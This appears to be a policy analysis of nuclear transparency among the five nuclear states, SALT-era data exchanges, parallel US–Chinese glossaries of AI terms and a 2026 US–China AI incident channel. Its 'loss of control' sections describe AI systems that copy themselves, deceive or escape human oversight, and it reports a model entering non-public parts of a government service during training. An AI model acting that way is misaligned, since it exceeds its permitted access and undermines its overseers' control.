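At the 2026 review conference, China also rejected the kind of negotiation in which the glossary would be useful. The American delegate, Christopher Yeaw, said the United States had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability and arms control. Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, replied on 29 April that the proposal was an attempt to shift the "special and primary responsibilities" of the country with the largest arsenal onto others, and that China had "no interest" in such attempts.

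Sun was answering a hostile speech in which Yeaw criticised China's nuclear build-up and repeated an American allegation that China conducted a banned nuclear test in 2020. China and Russia regretted that Washington had not taken up opportunities to negotiate a successor to New START. China's refusal of one American proposal in such poor circumstances does not prove that it will never negotiate. But the refusal is hard to reconcile with the hope that years of shared definitions would make China more willing to start negotiating.

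The five states' joint conduct is at least as damaging to the theory. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five "worked together to methodically eliminate" more specific commitments from the draft outcome document, even as their diplomats accused one another in public. Those commitments concerned the number of their nuclear weapons and the role these play in their policies. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight, although the conference president also wanted a short text that would give delegates less to dispute. The final version asked the nuclear-weapon states only for "constructive dialogue" that could facilitate later arms control discussions.

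The five did not agree on everything. The United States also tried to remove support for the nuclear test-ban treaty, but the great majority of members prevented it. But the drafts had become less demanding on transparency. Under the 2022 draft, the five would have developed a standard reporting form and presented reports twice in each review cycle. The 2026 draft's main provision on their reports was a discussion at the next review conference. Neither draft was adopted.

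### Weak steps, bad relations or a substitute

One explanation is that the steps were too weak to lead to more openness. A government can agree to a glossary that has no counting rules and submit a report that has no figures without ever having a reason to do more. Dunn (2019), in *Transparency*, wrote that the glossary was "widely regarded as having had limited results". He considered contacts between armed forces a more tangible and effective way to be open about nuclear activities. This explanation fits the period from 2019 to 2021, when the five states were cooperating fairly well and China's reports still contained no numbers.

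Another explanation is that political relations worsened. Berger and Chalmers noted in October 2014 that the P5 process had begun in a very different environment. Relations have therefore been poor for almost all of the glossary's existence, and the stepwise theory may never have had a fair test. Dunn judged that some transparency steps would be too difficult until relations among the great powers improved, but they got worse. By the end of 2024, according to SIPRI's *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security*, strategic dialogue between Russia and the United States had effectively ceased, and disputes over Taiwan and sanctions were undermining nuclear talks between Washington and Beijing.

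Bad relations explain the behaviour of the other four better than they explain China's. Britain, Russia and the United States withheld information they had once published. Hartwell and Spilman found the American and British delegations somewhat less supportive of new transparency measures in 2025 than in 2024. China had no practice of publishing such information in the first place. Even in 2004, when relations were calmer, it said only that its arsenal was the smallest of the five.

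The least charitable explanation is that the five, or some of them, wanted the glossary and reports as substitutes for disclosure. King's College London's *The P5 Process* (2020) mentions concerns that some of the five might use the process as an excuse to avoid bilateral talks on nuclear policy. It also advises them to counter the impression that their work before review conferences is "damage limitation" against criticism over disarmament. China has since used existing measures as reasons not to adopt others. It has opposed a standard reporting template, arguing that the common reporting framework is enough, and it now presents its no-first-use pledge as the most practical form of transparency.

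Some evidence also counts against this view. Chinese experts helped to write difficult definitions about warhead inspections that would impress very few people outside the field. If China had wanted only something to display, it could have filled the second edition with terms borrowed from the IAEA. China may also have begun the work sincerely and later found it useful for deflecting requests. Nobody outside the Chinese government can tell from the published documents alone what it intended.

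Future events could help to separate the explanations, as could the working group's drafts if the five ever release them.

| Explanation | If relations improve but the steps stay the same | If another state offers to exchange totals | What the drafts might contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps too weak | China's reports stay much the same | China negotiates over the terms | Little discussion of how to count weapons |
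| Bad relations | China begins to add figures | China refuses now but accepts after a thaw | Contested terms that the five dropped as relations worsened |
| Substitute for disclosure | China's reports stay much the same | China refuses and cites its reports or its pledge | Chinese objections to terms that would lead to figures |

On present evidence, bad relations best explain why the meetings are held at a lower level and why the other governments have become more secretive. They don't explain China's silence about numbers well, because that silence began earlier. China's refusals in 2023 and 2025 look more like substitution, because other states proposed a stronger form of openness and China defended the weaker one. But those states offered China nothing in return for publishing figures. To test the substitution explanation properly, they would have to offer something China wants, such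 as a limit on American forces. The United States and the Soviet Union began to exchange figures as part of a bargain of that kind.

### How the Soviet Union came to give figures

An official from one of the five told Hoell and Persbo that the idea for the glossary came from American–Soviet treaty negotiations. The comparison is useful because the Soviet Union was at least as secretive as China is now. During the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I, 1969–1972), the Soviet delegation gave no figures for its own forces, so the two sides worked from American ones. The delegation also refused to agree on a precise definition of a "heavy" missile. In a transcript from the National Security Archive, an American collection of declassified documents, a Soviet participant recalls that even top ambassadors did not know their country's military doctrine.

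The SALT I agreement on offensive weapons stopped both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, without listing how many each already had. Seven years later, the SALT II negotiators defined the weapons that the treaty would limit and, in a memorandum signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, agreed how many of each the two countries had. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces the data.

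| Category | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 550 | 576 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Of these, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,504 |

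(The totals are the sums of the launchers and bombers in each column.)

Each category in the memorandum depended on a definition. The two governments had to agree which aircraft were heavy bombers before either could state how many it had. The figures mattered because there was a limit to compare them with. FAS recounts that Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 on a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side. By the agreed data, the Soviet Union was 104 over that ceiling and the United States was 116 under it. The P5 glossary contains definitions but no figures, and it sets no limit that would require them.

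SALT II also shows that such arrangements can be fragile. According to a volume from the PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, the US Senate never ratified it and President Carter withdrew it from consideration. The two countries had promised to update the data when the treaty entered into force, so they never had to. But the Soviet government had accepted official figures for its own forces. Under the START treaty, which entered into force in 1994, the two sides exchanged the numbers and locations of their missiles and bombers and allowed inspections.

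The stepwise theory therefore describes American–Soviet arms control reasonably well. The two countries went from the opening of SALT I to the agreed data in less than ten years. The P5 set up their glossary group in 2011 and have exchanged no comparable data in the fifteen years since. Three conditions helped the United States and the Soviet Union, and China's position differs on at least two of them.

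A binding negotiation mattered most. The Soviet Union gave figures as part of a bargain that would also limit American forces, whereas China would get no limits in return for adding a number to its national report. A treaty can also keep information moving when relations are poor. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but American and Russian officials continued to meet in the New START commission, which handled disputes and technical questions, until October 2021. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented the commission from meeting, they still agreed to exchange data from missile test flights. The war in Ukraine eventually ended this cooperation, so a treaty doesn't make openness permanent. But the cooperation had lasted for years despite the kind of poor relations that people often blame for the lack of progress among the five.

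Rough parity also helped. Hartwell and Spilman note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated transparency measures only after their strategic arsenals had become nearly equal in the early 1970s. Their forces still differed greatly. FAS's *SALT 1* describes an American lead in bombers and warheads and a Soviet advantage in the payload of some missiles, so each side had something the other wanted to limit. China's estimated 600 warheads are about a sixth of the 3,750 the United States declared for September 2020. Equal ceilings would either leave China room to expand or require very deep American cuts, and a ceiling for each country at its present level would make the inequality official.

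If China will give figures only once it is near parity, the wait could be long and dangerous, because either the United States would have to reduce its arsenal greatly or China would have to keep building. China demands that the largest powers disarm first, but it has been building up its own arsenal in the meantime. An agreement that set different limits for different weapons might avoid the problem, though none of the five has proposed one that the others would accept.

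China and the United States already have the third condition, satellites. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos and submarines from space, and in 1972 they promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. Negotiators limited launchers partly because satellites could see them, whereas nobody could count warheads from orbit. American intelligence probably learned little from the Soviet figures, but Moscow had now vouched for them, and the United States could challenge them if its own count differed.

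China declaring how many missile silos it has built would be a fairly close equivalent. The United States can already see the silos by satellite, and the total would not reveal which of them contain missiles. China could therefore give a first official figure without losing the uncertainty that protects its land-based force.

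## American and Chinese glossaries of AI terms

The American and Chinese governments have not agreed on definitions for AI like those the SALT II negotiators wrote for missiles and bombers. Experts from the two countries, acting unofficially, have published glossaries of AI terms since 2024, but each team writes its own definitions, and the glossaries show where they differ.

### An unofficial dialogue

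The experts belong to a Track 2 dialogue, whose participants have no authority to commit their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run it since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The teams meet in neutral countries, with private funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

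Some of the participants probably know their governments' thinking well. Colin Kahl, who was leading the American team in early 2025, had been under secretary of defense for policy. The Chinese glossary group included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

Several participants described the early rounds at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, recalled that each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. If one country believes that its rival doesn't understand these failures, it has a reason to hurry and neglect its own safeguards. From the memos, each team learned that the other did understand them. The teams also worked through hypothetical crises, such as an accident with an AI-enabled weapon, and designed some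 so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident.

The lack of shared definitions was a recurring obstacle. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that everyone agreed on the need to manage risks but that the question of what those risks were kept coming up.

### Why the teams wrote separate definitions

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, cited the P5 glossary as a precedent. Xiao reasoned that if five governments could agree on nuclear terms after ten years of difficult discussions, Chinese and American experts could try to do the same for AI. The experts wrote parallel glossaries, in which each side defines the same terms separately, rather than copying the P5's consensus method, which let any government keep a term out.

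Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams preferred to compare what each government's agencies had published rather than seek "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition". Dong added that the teams discussed "meaningful human control" to find out how each country's technology and security culture shape its view of AI, which a single agreed definition would have hidden.

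Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) describes the aim a little differently. Its passage on "Standardizing AI Terminology" proposes a comprehensive manual of terms to foster common understanding "while acknowledging differences". It reports that by February 2023 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and that 25 of these had "joint interpretation". The Chinese team may have hoped for more agreement than the American team, or the two may have been describing the same work in different words.

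The two sides propose terms and agree on a list. Each team then writes its own entries, from official documents where it can, and the teams compare their entries at a meeting. Each institution publishes and revises its own glossary.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | The teams discuss their first six terms in Munich, including autonomous weapons systems |
| August 2024 | Both publish their first glossaries |
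| 13–14 February 2025 | In Munich, they propose 20 terms related to AI risk and each defines nine |
| March 2025 | The American team adds nine terms on 15 March; CISS posts its Part I on 22 March |
| 20 January 2026 | The American team adds one term; CISS posts its Part II, on "loss of control" |
| June 2026 | CISS publishes a report on AI in both countries, with no new glossary |

The two 2024 glossaries each have 26 main entries under the same five headings, so the teams had agreed on what to define. Some terms still fitted one country better than the other. American officers use "decision point" for a moment when a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese team found no exact equivalent, so it defined "decision-making" instead, as what commanders do after they receive an order and study their superior's intentions. If the two countries agreed to keep a human at every decision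 point, American planners could list those moments in advance, while Chinese officers might think of one decision at the start.

The nine terms of 2025 are more ambitious. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) presents them as a way to understand the security risks of AI. In the Brookings version (2024), which the American team updates as it adds terms, they include catastrophic risk, intentional and unintentional escalation, and strategic stability. The P5 never managed an entry for strategic stability, but the American experts could publish their own definition because they needed nobody else's consent. They define it as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force first.

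The work has slowed since January 2026. The teams met again in Munich that February and discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, according to Tsinghua CISS. The June report lists three terminology reports from each side and does not announce a fourth. Sun Chenghao suggests in the report that the two countries extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. Sun adds that Track 2 experts could begin by discussing which systems the principle would cover. That discussion would be an obvious next task for the terminology group.

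### Five terms compared

The table condenses the two teams' definitions. The Chinese entries come from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), except the last, which is from its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence | Theories, methods, technologies and systems that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence and obtain optimal results |
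| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | No single definition; China's official division into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems |
| Meaningful human control | Informed, conscious decisions; enough information to judge legality; a tested weapon and trained operators | Human confirmation at critical points, such as verifying the target and before the strike |
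| Transparency | The extent to which information about an AI system is available to individuals | Humans can clearly understand, explain and trust what the system does, without harm to national interests |
| Loss of control | Humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system | The system fails to operate as humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

The definitions of artificial intelligence differ least in practice. The US Department of Defense defines it as an ability of machines, while a 2018 Chinese white paper on standards also includes theories and methods. If each government had to list its military AI projects, a Chinese official could include a mathematician's work on a learning method, while an American might list only working systems. Both definitions are broad enough to cover an old chess program as well as the most capable current models, so a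 government that wanted to regulate only the latter would need another term.

The two countries differ much more over autonomous weapons. The American definition, from a 2023 Pentagon directive, depends on what the weapon can do. It includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, if they can also attack without further instructions. It doesn't imply that such weapons are wrong. The directive separately requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

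The Chinese team reproduces a paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022. The paper lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be terminated once active, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its environment in ways that go beyond what humans predict. China says unacceptable systems should have all five, and that the list isn't exhaustive.

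Suppose a drone circles over a battlefield, chooses a vehicle and attacks it, but its operator can call it back at any time. It is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. China would not call it unacceptable, because somebody can terminate the mission. If the drone had no recall function but couldn't learn, it would still lack one of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. It would not be acceptable either, because China requires acceptable weapons to allow human intervention at any time. Many of the weapons that worry other governments could fall into this gap between the two Chinese categories.

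A ban on China's unacceptable category would forbid very little, since few commanders would want a weapon that killed indiscriminately and nobody could stop. China could support such a ban and still develop most of the weapons that fit the American definition. China also warns in its paper that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. An American negotiator who heard only that China wanted to ban "autonomous weapons" could badly misread the proposal, and the Chinese entry helps to prevent that.

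"Meaningful human control" is not an official term in either country's entry. The Chinese team says this explicitly, calling it a concept that scholars developed, and the American team quotes a 2015 paper by the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The choice of definition could still decide whether a particular attack was permissible. For example, a trained officer might study an area, establish that only enemy radars are there, and launch a well-tested weapon to find and destroy them. That arguably meets the American test, but it fails the Chinese one because nobody confirms each radar before the weapon hits it.

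A strike can also meet the Chinese definition but not the American one. A tired operator who approves each target in two seconds, seeing only a coloured box on a screen, has confirmed the strike as the Chinese definition requires. The American definition would exclude this because the operator lacks the information to judge whether the attack is lawful. Although the Chinese test is easier to check from a record of who pressed which button, the American test better describes what a human is supposed to contribute.

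### Transparency and national interests

The American definition of transparency comes from a draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It covers information ranging from design decisions and training data to how a system was deployed and by whom. The Chinese definition covers similar information, including algorithms, data and decisions, but adds that transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests and the interests of all stakeholders".

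The condition resembles China's insistence on "undiminished security for all" in nuclear transparency. If a Chinese company's model helped someone attack a power grid and American officials asked what data it had been trained on, the company could refuse to answer on grounds of national interest and still be transparent by the Chinese definition.

The American definition contains no such exception, but the US government would not publish the design of a classified targeting system either, because its exceptions are in secrecy law. The practical difference may therefore be smaller than the two entries suggest. But the Chinese wording lets an agency withhold information and deny that it is being less transparent, whereas an American agency would have to admit this and could then defend its reasons.

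Both teams also define transparency as something a user or operator needs from an AI system, whereas the P5 glossary is about disclosure by states. Neither AI glossary has a term for one government telling another what it has built, the kind of transparency arms control would require.

### Two ideas of losing control

The Chinese team found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese literature. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the entry, started from the ordinary meaning of control and from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a policy document. The framework describes a future AI whose intelligence jumps unexpectedly and which acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The American experts cite no source for their definition, which mentions deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes.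 Both teams thus had in mind an AI system that escapes human direction, and they probably agree more closely on this than on any other serious risk.

Li's definition goes further in two ways. Because of the word "or", a system has gone out of control whenever it fails to operate as humans intended, even if they can switch it off. A warehouse robot that delivers boxes to the wrong shelf would meet this definition. Li also includes a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, in which terrorists use an AI model to learn how to build them. American specialists would normally call that misuse, because the model would be obeying its user.

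These differences would matter if the two governments promised to warn each other about losses of control. China might report a terrorist's use of a chatbot and wonder why the United States had not reported a similar case. The United States might expect a call only when nobody could stop a system, and so overestimate the danger when China warned of a malfunctioning one.

Li also borrows two tests from international law, which courts have used to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" is narrower and requires proof that the state directly ordered the act in question. Li suggests applying both tests to AI systems by analogy. A company that trained an AI agent and set it to work might then have overall control of the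 agent, but not effective control of an attack the company never ordered. The idea is interesting because it connects the technical question of who can stop a system to the legal one of who is responsible. It would need care, though, because an autonomous system by design takes many actions that nobody ordered, and under the narrower test almost all of those actions would count as out of control.

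### Numbers for a catastrophe

The American team defines two of its risk terms with numerical thresholds. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. An existential risk has the same thresholds, applied to the whole world. The team cites a book on American defence planning in the 1960s, when officials used similar percentages to decide how much of the Soviet Union their nuclear forces had to be able to destroy.

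The figures make the definitions easier to apply but produce some strange results. Twenty percent of the population is about 68 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China, so an engineered disease that permanently harmed 100 million people would count as catastrophic in the United States but not in China. A power failure that shut down half of a country's infrastructure for an hour would arguably count anywhere, since the damage need not be permanent. Many writers on AI also reserve "existential" for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, which is far worse than harm to a fifth of the world's people.

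Still, these thresholds are much easier to criticize and improve than a phrase such as "serious harm".

### The technical standards

The two countries already have another source of common vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI concepts and terms from a joint committee of the two main international standards bodies. China also has its own national standard, GB/T 41867-2022, which was released in October 2022 and took effect in May 2023.

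The Chinese and international standards match closely on basic technical terms. The Chinese definitions of machine learning, deep learning and neural networks, which CISS quotes, follow the international wording almost phrase by phrase. Both standards describe machine learning as optimising a model's parameters by computation so that its behaviour reflects data or experience. Both also include the same note that biological neurons first inspired neural networks but that most work has since moved away from that inspiration. The Chinese standard also covers computing hardware, with terms such as "artificial intelligence cluster", which means a group of AI computing units under unified control.

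The American team could have used the international standard too, but took its technical definitions mainly from the Department of Defense and a national commission on AI. One result is a needless difference in how the two glossaries define "AI lifecycle". The international definition, which CISS cites from a Chinese white paper, ends when a system goes out of use. The American definition has five steps and ends with continuous training and updates. A duty to keep records for the whole lifecycle would therefore cover a model's retirement under the international definition, but might not under the American one.

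The standards show that Chinese and foreign experts can agree on definitions of technical AI terms. Engineers who share a definition of a neural network can discuss how to test one, but their governments will still have to decide when a human must approve an attack.

### What official documents have in common

A glossary records what a few experts think a term means. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, instead studied how governments and companies discuss these subjects in their own documents. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents and read them in the original languages. They extracted 430 passages, sorted them by the risk or governance method discussed, and rated the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

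| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

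(The table lists the main subjects in each group.)

The two countries agree more about what can go wrong than about what to do. Both worry that users know too little about the AI systems they deal with, but they overlap only weakly on information disclosure as a way of governing AI. Siddiqui and colleagues gave transparency a strong rating, but they were comparing what users should be told about products. The rating is therefore compatible with the Chinese glossary's exception for national interests, and it is not evidence that the two governments want to be transparent with each other.

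The same word can also refer to different tests. In American documents on chemical and biological weapons, the test is how much an AI system helps someone build such a weapon, compared with what is already on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass such a test by refusing to name a poison, even if it would help a chemist solve the practical problems of making one.

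The study has some weaknesses. The researchers did not measure how consistently different readers would sort the same passages, although two of them rated each case of overlap independently and discussed their disagreements. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from government agencies, and the analysis relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded. The collection includes 13 Chinese company documents but only three American ones. It also predates Li's glossary entry. In 2024 the researchers found only some Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but the following year Li quoted a policy framework on that danger.

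Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and that standards bodies discuss reliability and robustness, but only as they relate to the safety of commercial products. This division seems sensible because the P5 also found it easier to agree on technical terms than on strategy.

### Parallel definitions or a common one

The main advantage of the parallel method is that neither side can veto a term. The teams have published definitions of strategic stability, autonomous weapons and loss of control, whereas the P5 left out most of the terms they disagreed on. The method is also quick. The American team published its nine definitions a month after the Munich session. And it can provide information about a government that publishes little. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the American participants, said in January 2025 that the United States had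 issued policies on military AI while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for public statements from the Chinese side. Even the remark that "meaningful human control" is not an official Chinese military term is therefore useful.

However, the method requires official definitions to compare, and often there are none. The Chinese team relies on encyclopaedias, dictionaries and scholars' views for many military terms, and each team had to write its own definition of "loss of control". The American team says none of its definitions is official or authoritative. A reader therefore can't always tell whether a difference in definitions is between the two governments or only between two groups of professors.

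Some difficult terms are missing even without a veto. Neither team's 2024 glossary defines artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches or surpasses human abilities across most tasks, and the American team has not added it since. At the 2025 event, the moderator said the Chinese participants were more sceptical about when or whether it would arrive. Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to it, while Xiao said that Chinese experts disagreed among themselves. Parallel entries might have been especially useful for this term.

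Readers also have to find the differences for themselves. Unlike the 2008 nuclear glossary, the AI glossaries are separate documents without joint notes, and they do not mark which 25 terms the two teams interpreted together. The teams presumably discussed why their entries differ, which is the most valuable thing a parallel glossary could record.

Each side may also define terms to suit itself. Dong (2025) argued in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that competition continues even though experts everywhere identify shared risks, partly because countries and companies promote accounts of AI risk that serve their own interests. Dong nevertheless saw this competition over definitions as a necessary part of learning about an uncertain technology. That is a fair defence of parallel glossaries at an early stage, but it gives neither side a reason to bring its definitions closer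 to the other's later.

Supporters sometimes credit the glossaries with more than the dates support. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps to fund the dialogue, said that the leaders' agreement of November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". But the American and Chinese glossaries are separate, and Brookings had reported the experts' agreement on that principle before the glossaries appeared. The dialogue itself may well have helped the two governments.

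Unofficial talks can produce a consensus text. Another group of American and Chinese experts, on the digital economy, met in Beijing in October 2025 and issued one, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Someone will eventually need to write a single definition for any rule that both governments have to follow.

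The parallel entries could make that easier by showing where to start. For example, both teams would say that control is lost when humans can no longer oversee an AI system. They could agree on that definition and use separate terms for malfunctions and terrorist misuse. The shared definition would be narrower than the Chinese one, but officials in each country would know what the other side meant by the term.

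## What China discloses about AI and through which channels

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but have not published a definition of an incident. The unofficial experts had already found that they disagreed about what "loss of control" covers, and officials now face the same problem. Most of what China discloses about AI comes from companies rather than from exchanges between governments. Chinese companies file documents with their own regulators and publish models and technical papers.

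### The road to the September agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The two governments did not follow it up until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, as Xiao and colleagues record. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would accomplish.

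By July the two governments were planning talks for September, the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued such talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

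The United States made its proposal on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent suggested that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, through a line of communication rather than a treaty. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his aim of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

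Greer kept export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the talks, so the United States was asking for information without offering to reopen those controls, the concession China has most wanted. But the proposed duty to report incidents would apply to both countries, so China would also learn about American incidents.

The official Chinese account was vaguer and did not mention the American proposal. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and as part of consultations on trade and the economy. China's Commerce Ministry later called the September talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries, so the meeting due in November would be the second.

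The participants were mostly economic officials. China's disarmament diplomats, who handle the P5 process, belong to the Foreign Ministry, which seems to have a limited role in the dialogue. On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge.

### What the two governments agreed

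During Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, the leaders agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the next day. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

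Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts match almost sentence for sentence but differ on the name of the technology and the date of the next meeting. The two governments' accounts have diverged further since then.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
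| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Agenda | Testing models before release, human authority over important decisions, incident alerts | Risks and benefits |
| Human control, as described after the November summit | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | AI always remains under human control |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement that the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. But Chinese officials have kept saying "artificial intelligence", including in their text of the agreement.

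The difference in wording may be harmless, since each side knows what the other means. But specialists normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a lawyer reading the American text in ten years could argue that the channel never covered ordinary chatbots, which the Chinese text plainly covers. A one-line definition in a shared glossary would settle the question.

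Three days after the agreement, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

### What counts as an incident

As of 17 November, the governments had not announced which incidents they will report, who will answer the line, or what either should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

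A recent case shows how hard it is to set the threshold for when Washington should tell Beijing about an AI incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service while the company was training and evaluating it internally. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

Bessent's original proposal probably would not have required telling China about the episode, because few people would call it a national security event for the United States or China. Under the Chinese experts' broader definition of loss of control, it would count. China might also want to know because the same model could have entered a Chinese system next. A threshold based on the harm done would exclude such a case, while one based on what the model did would include it but also produce many more alerts.

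Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations and published its report through Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The September talks had been short of time, so China and the US planned to take up specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian proposed starting with a shared classification of risks, because the two sides cannot coordinate a response to a "major risk" if they define it differently.

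It then said the channel would need to define which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a government that fails to report. The last item is the most surprising, because China has resisted fixed obligations in its nuclear reporting, and Yuyuan Tantian, a commentator close to the state, was asking for consequences. But Yuyuan Tantian doesn't speak for the government, and no Chinese official has publicly made the same demand.

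The content of an alert matters as much as the threshold for sending it. Suppose a Chinese company finds that one of its models has copied itself to servers abroad. A message saying only that an incident had occurred would let American officials prepare, but to find the copies they would need the model's name, the servers' addresses and some idea of how the model behaves. Each detail would also reveal something about Chinese technology or security. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder even that.

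### The November round

Bessent set out American expectations in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two sides would exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also lists the direct alert line as part of the plan. Bessent expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue.

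Sharing a testing method discloses relatively little. A company can explain how it checks whether a model helps people make chemical weapons without revealing its own model's results. This makes it easier to agree to exchange methods than results, but the two governments could compare methods for years and still not know which models worry the other.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting overshadowed by new American restrictions on AI chips. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI. The account does not mention the incident channel or a round of the dialogue.

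Bessent claimed a more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview, Bessent gave a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picked its own target in a small skirmish would break only the first rule. The Chinese account includes only the general principle that AI should stay under human control.

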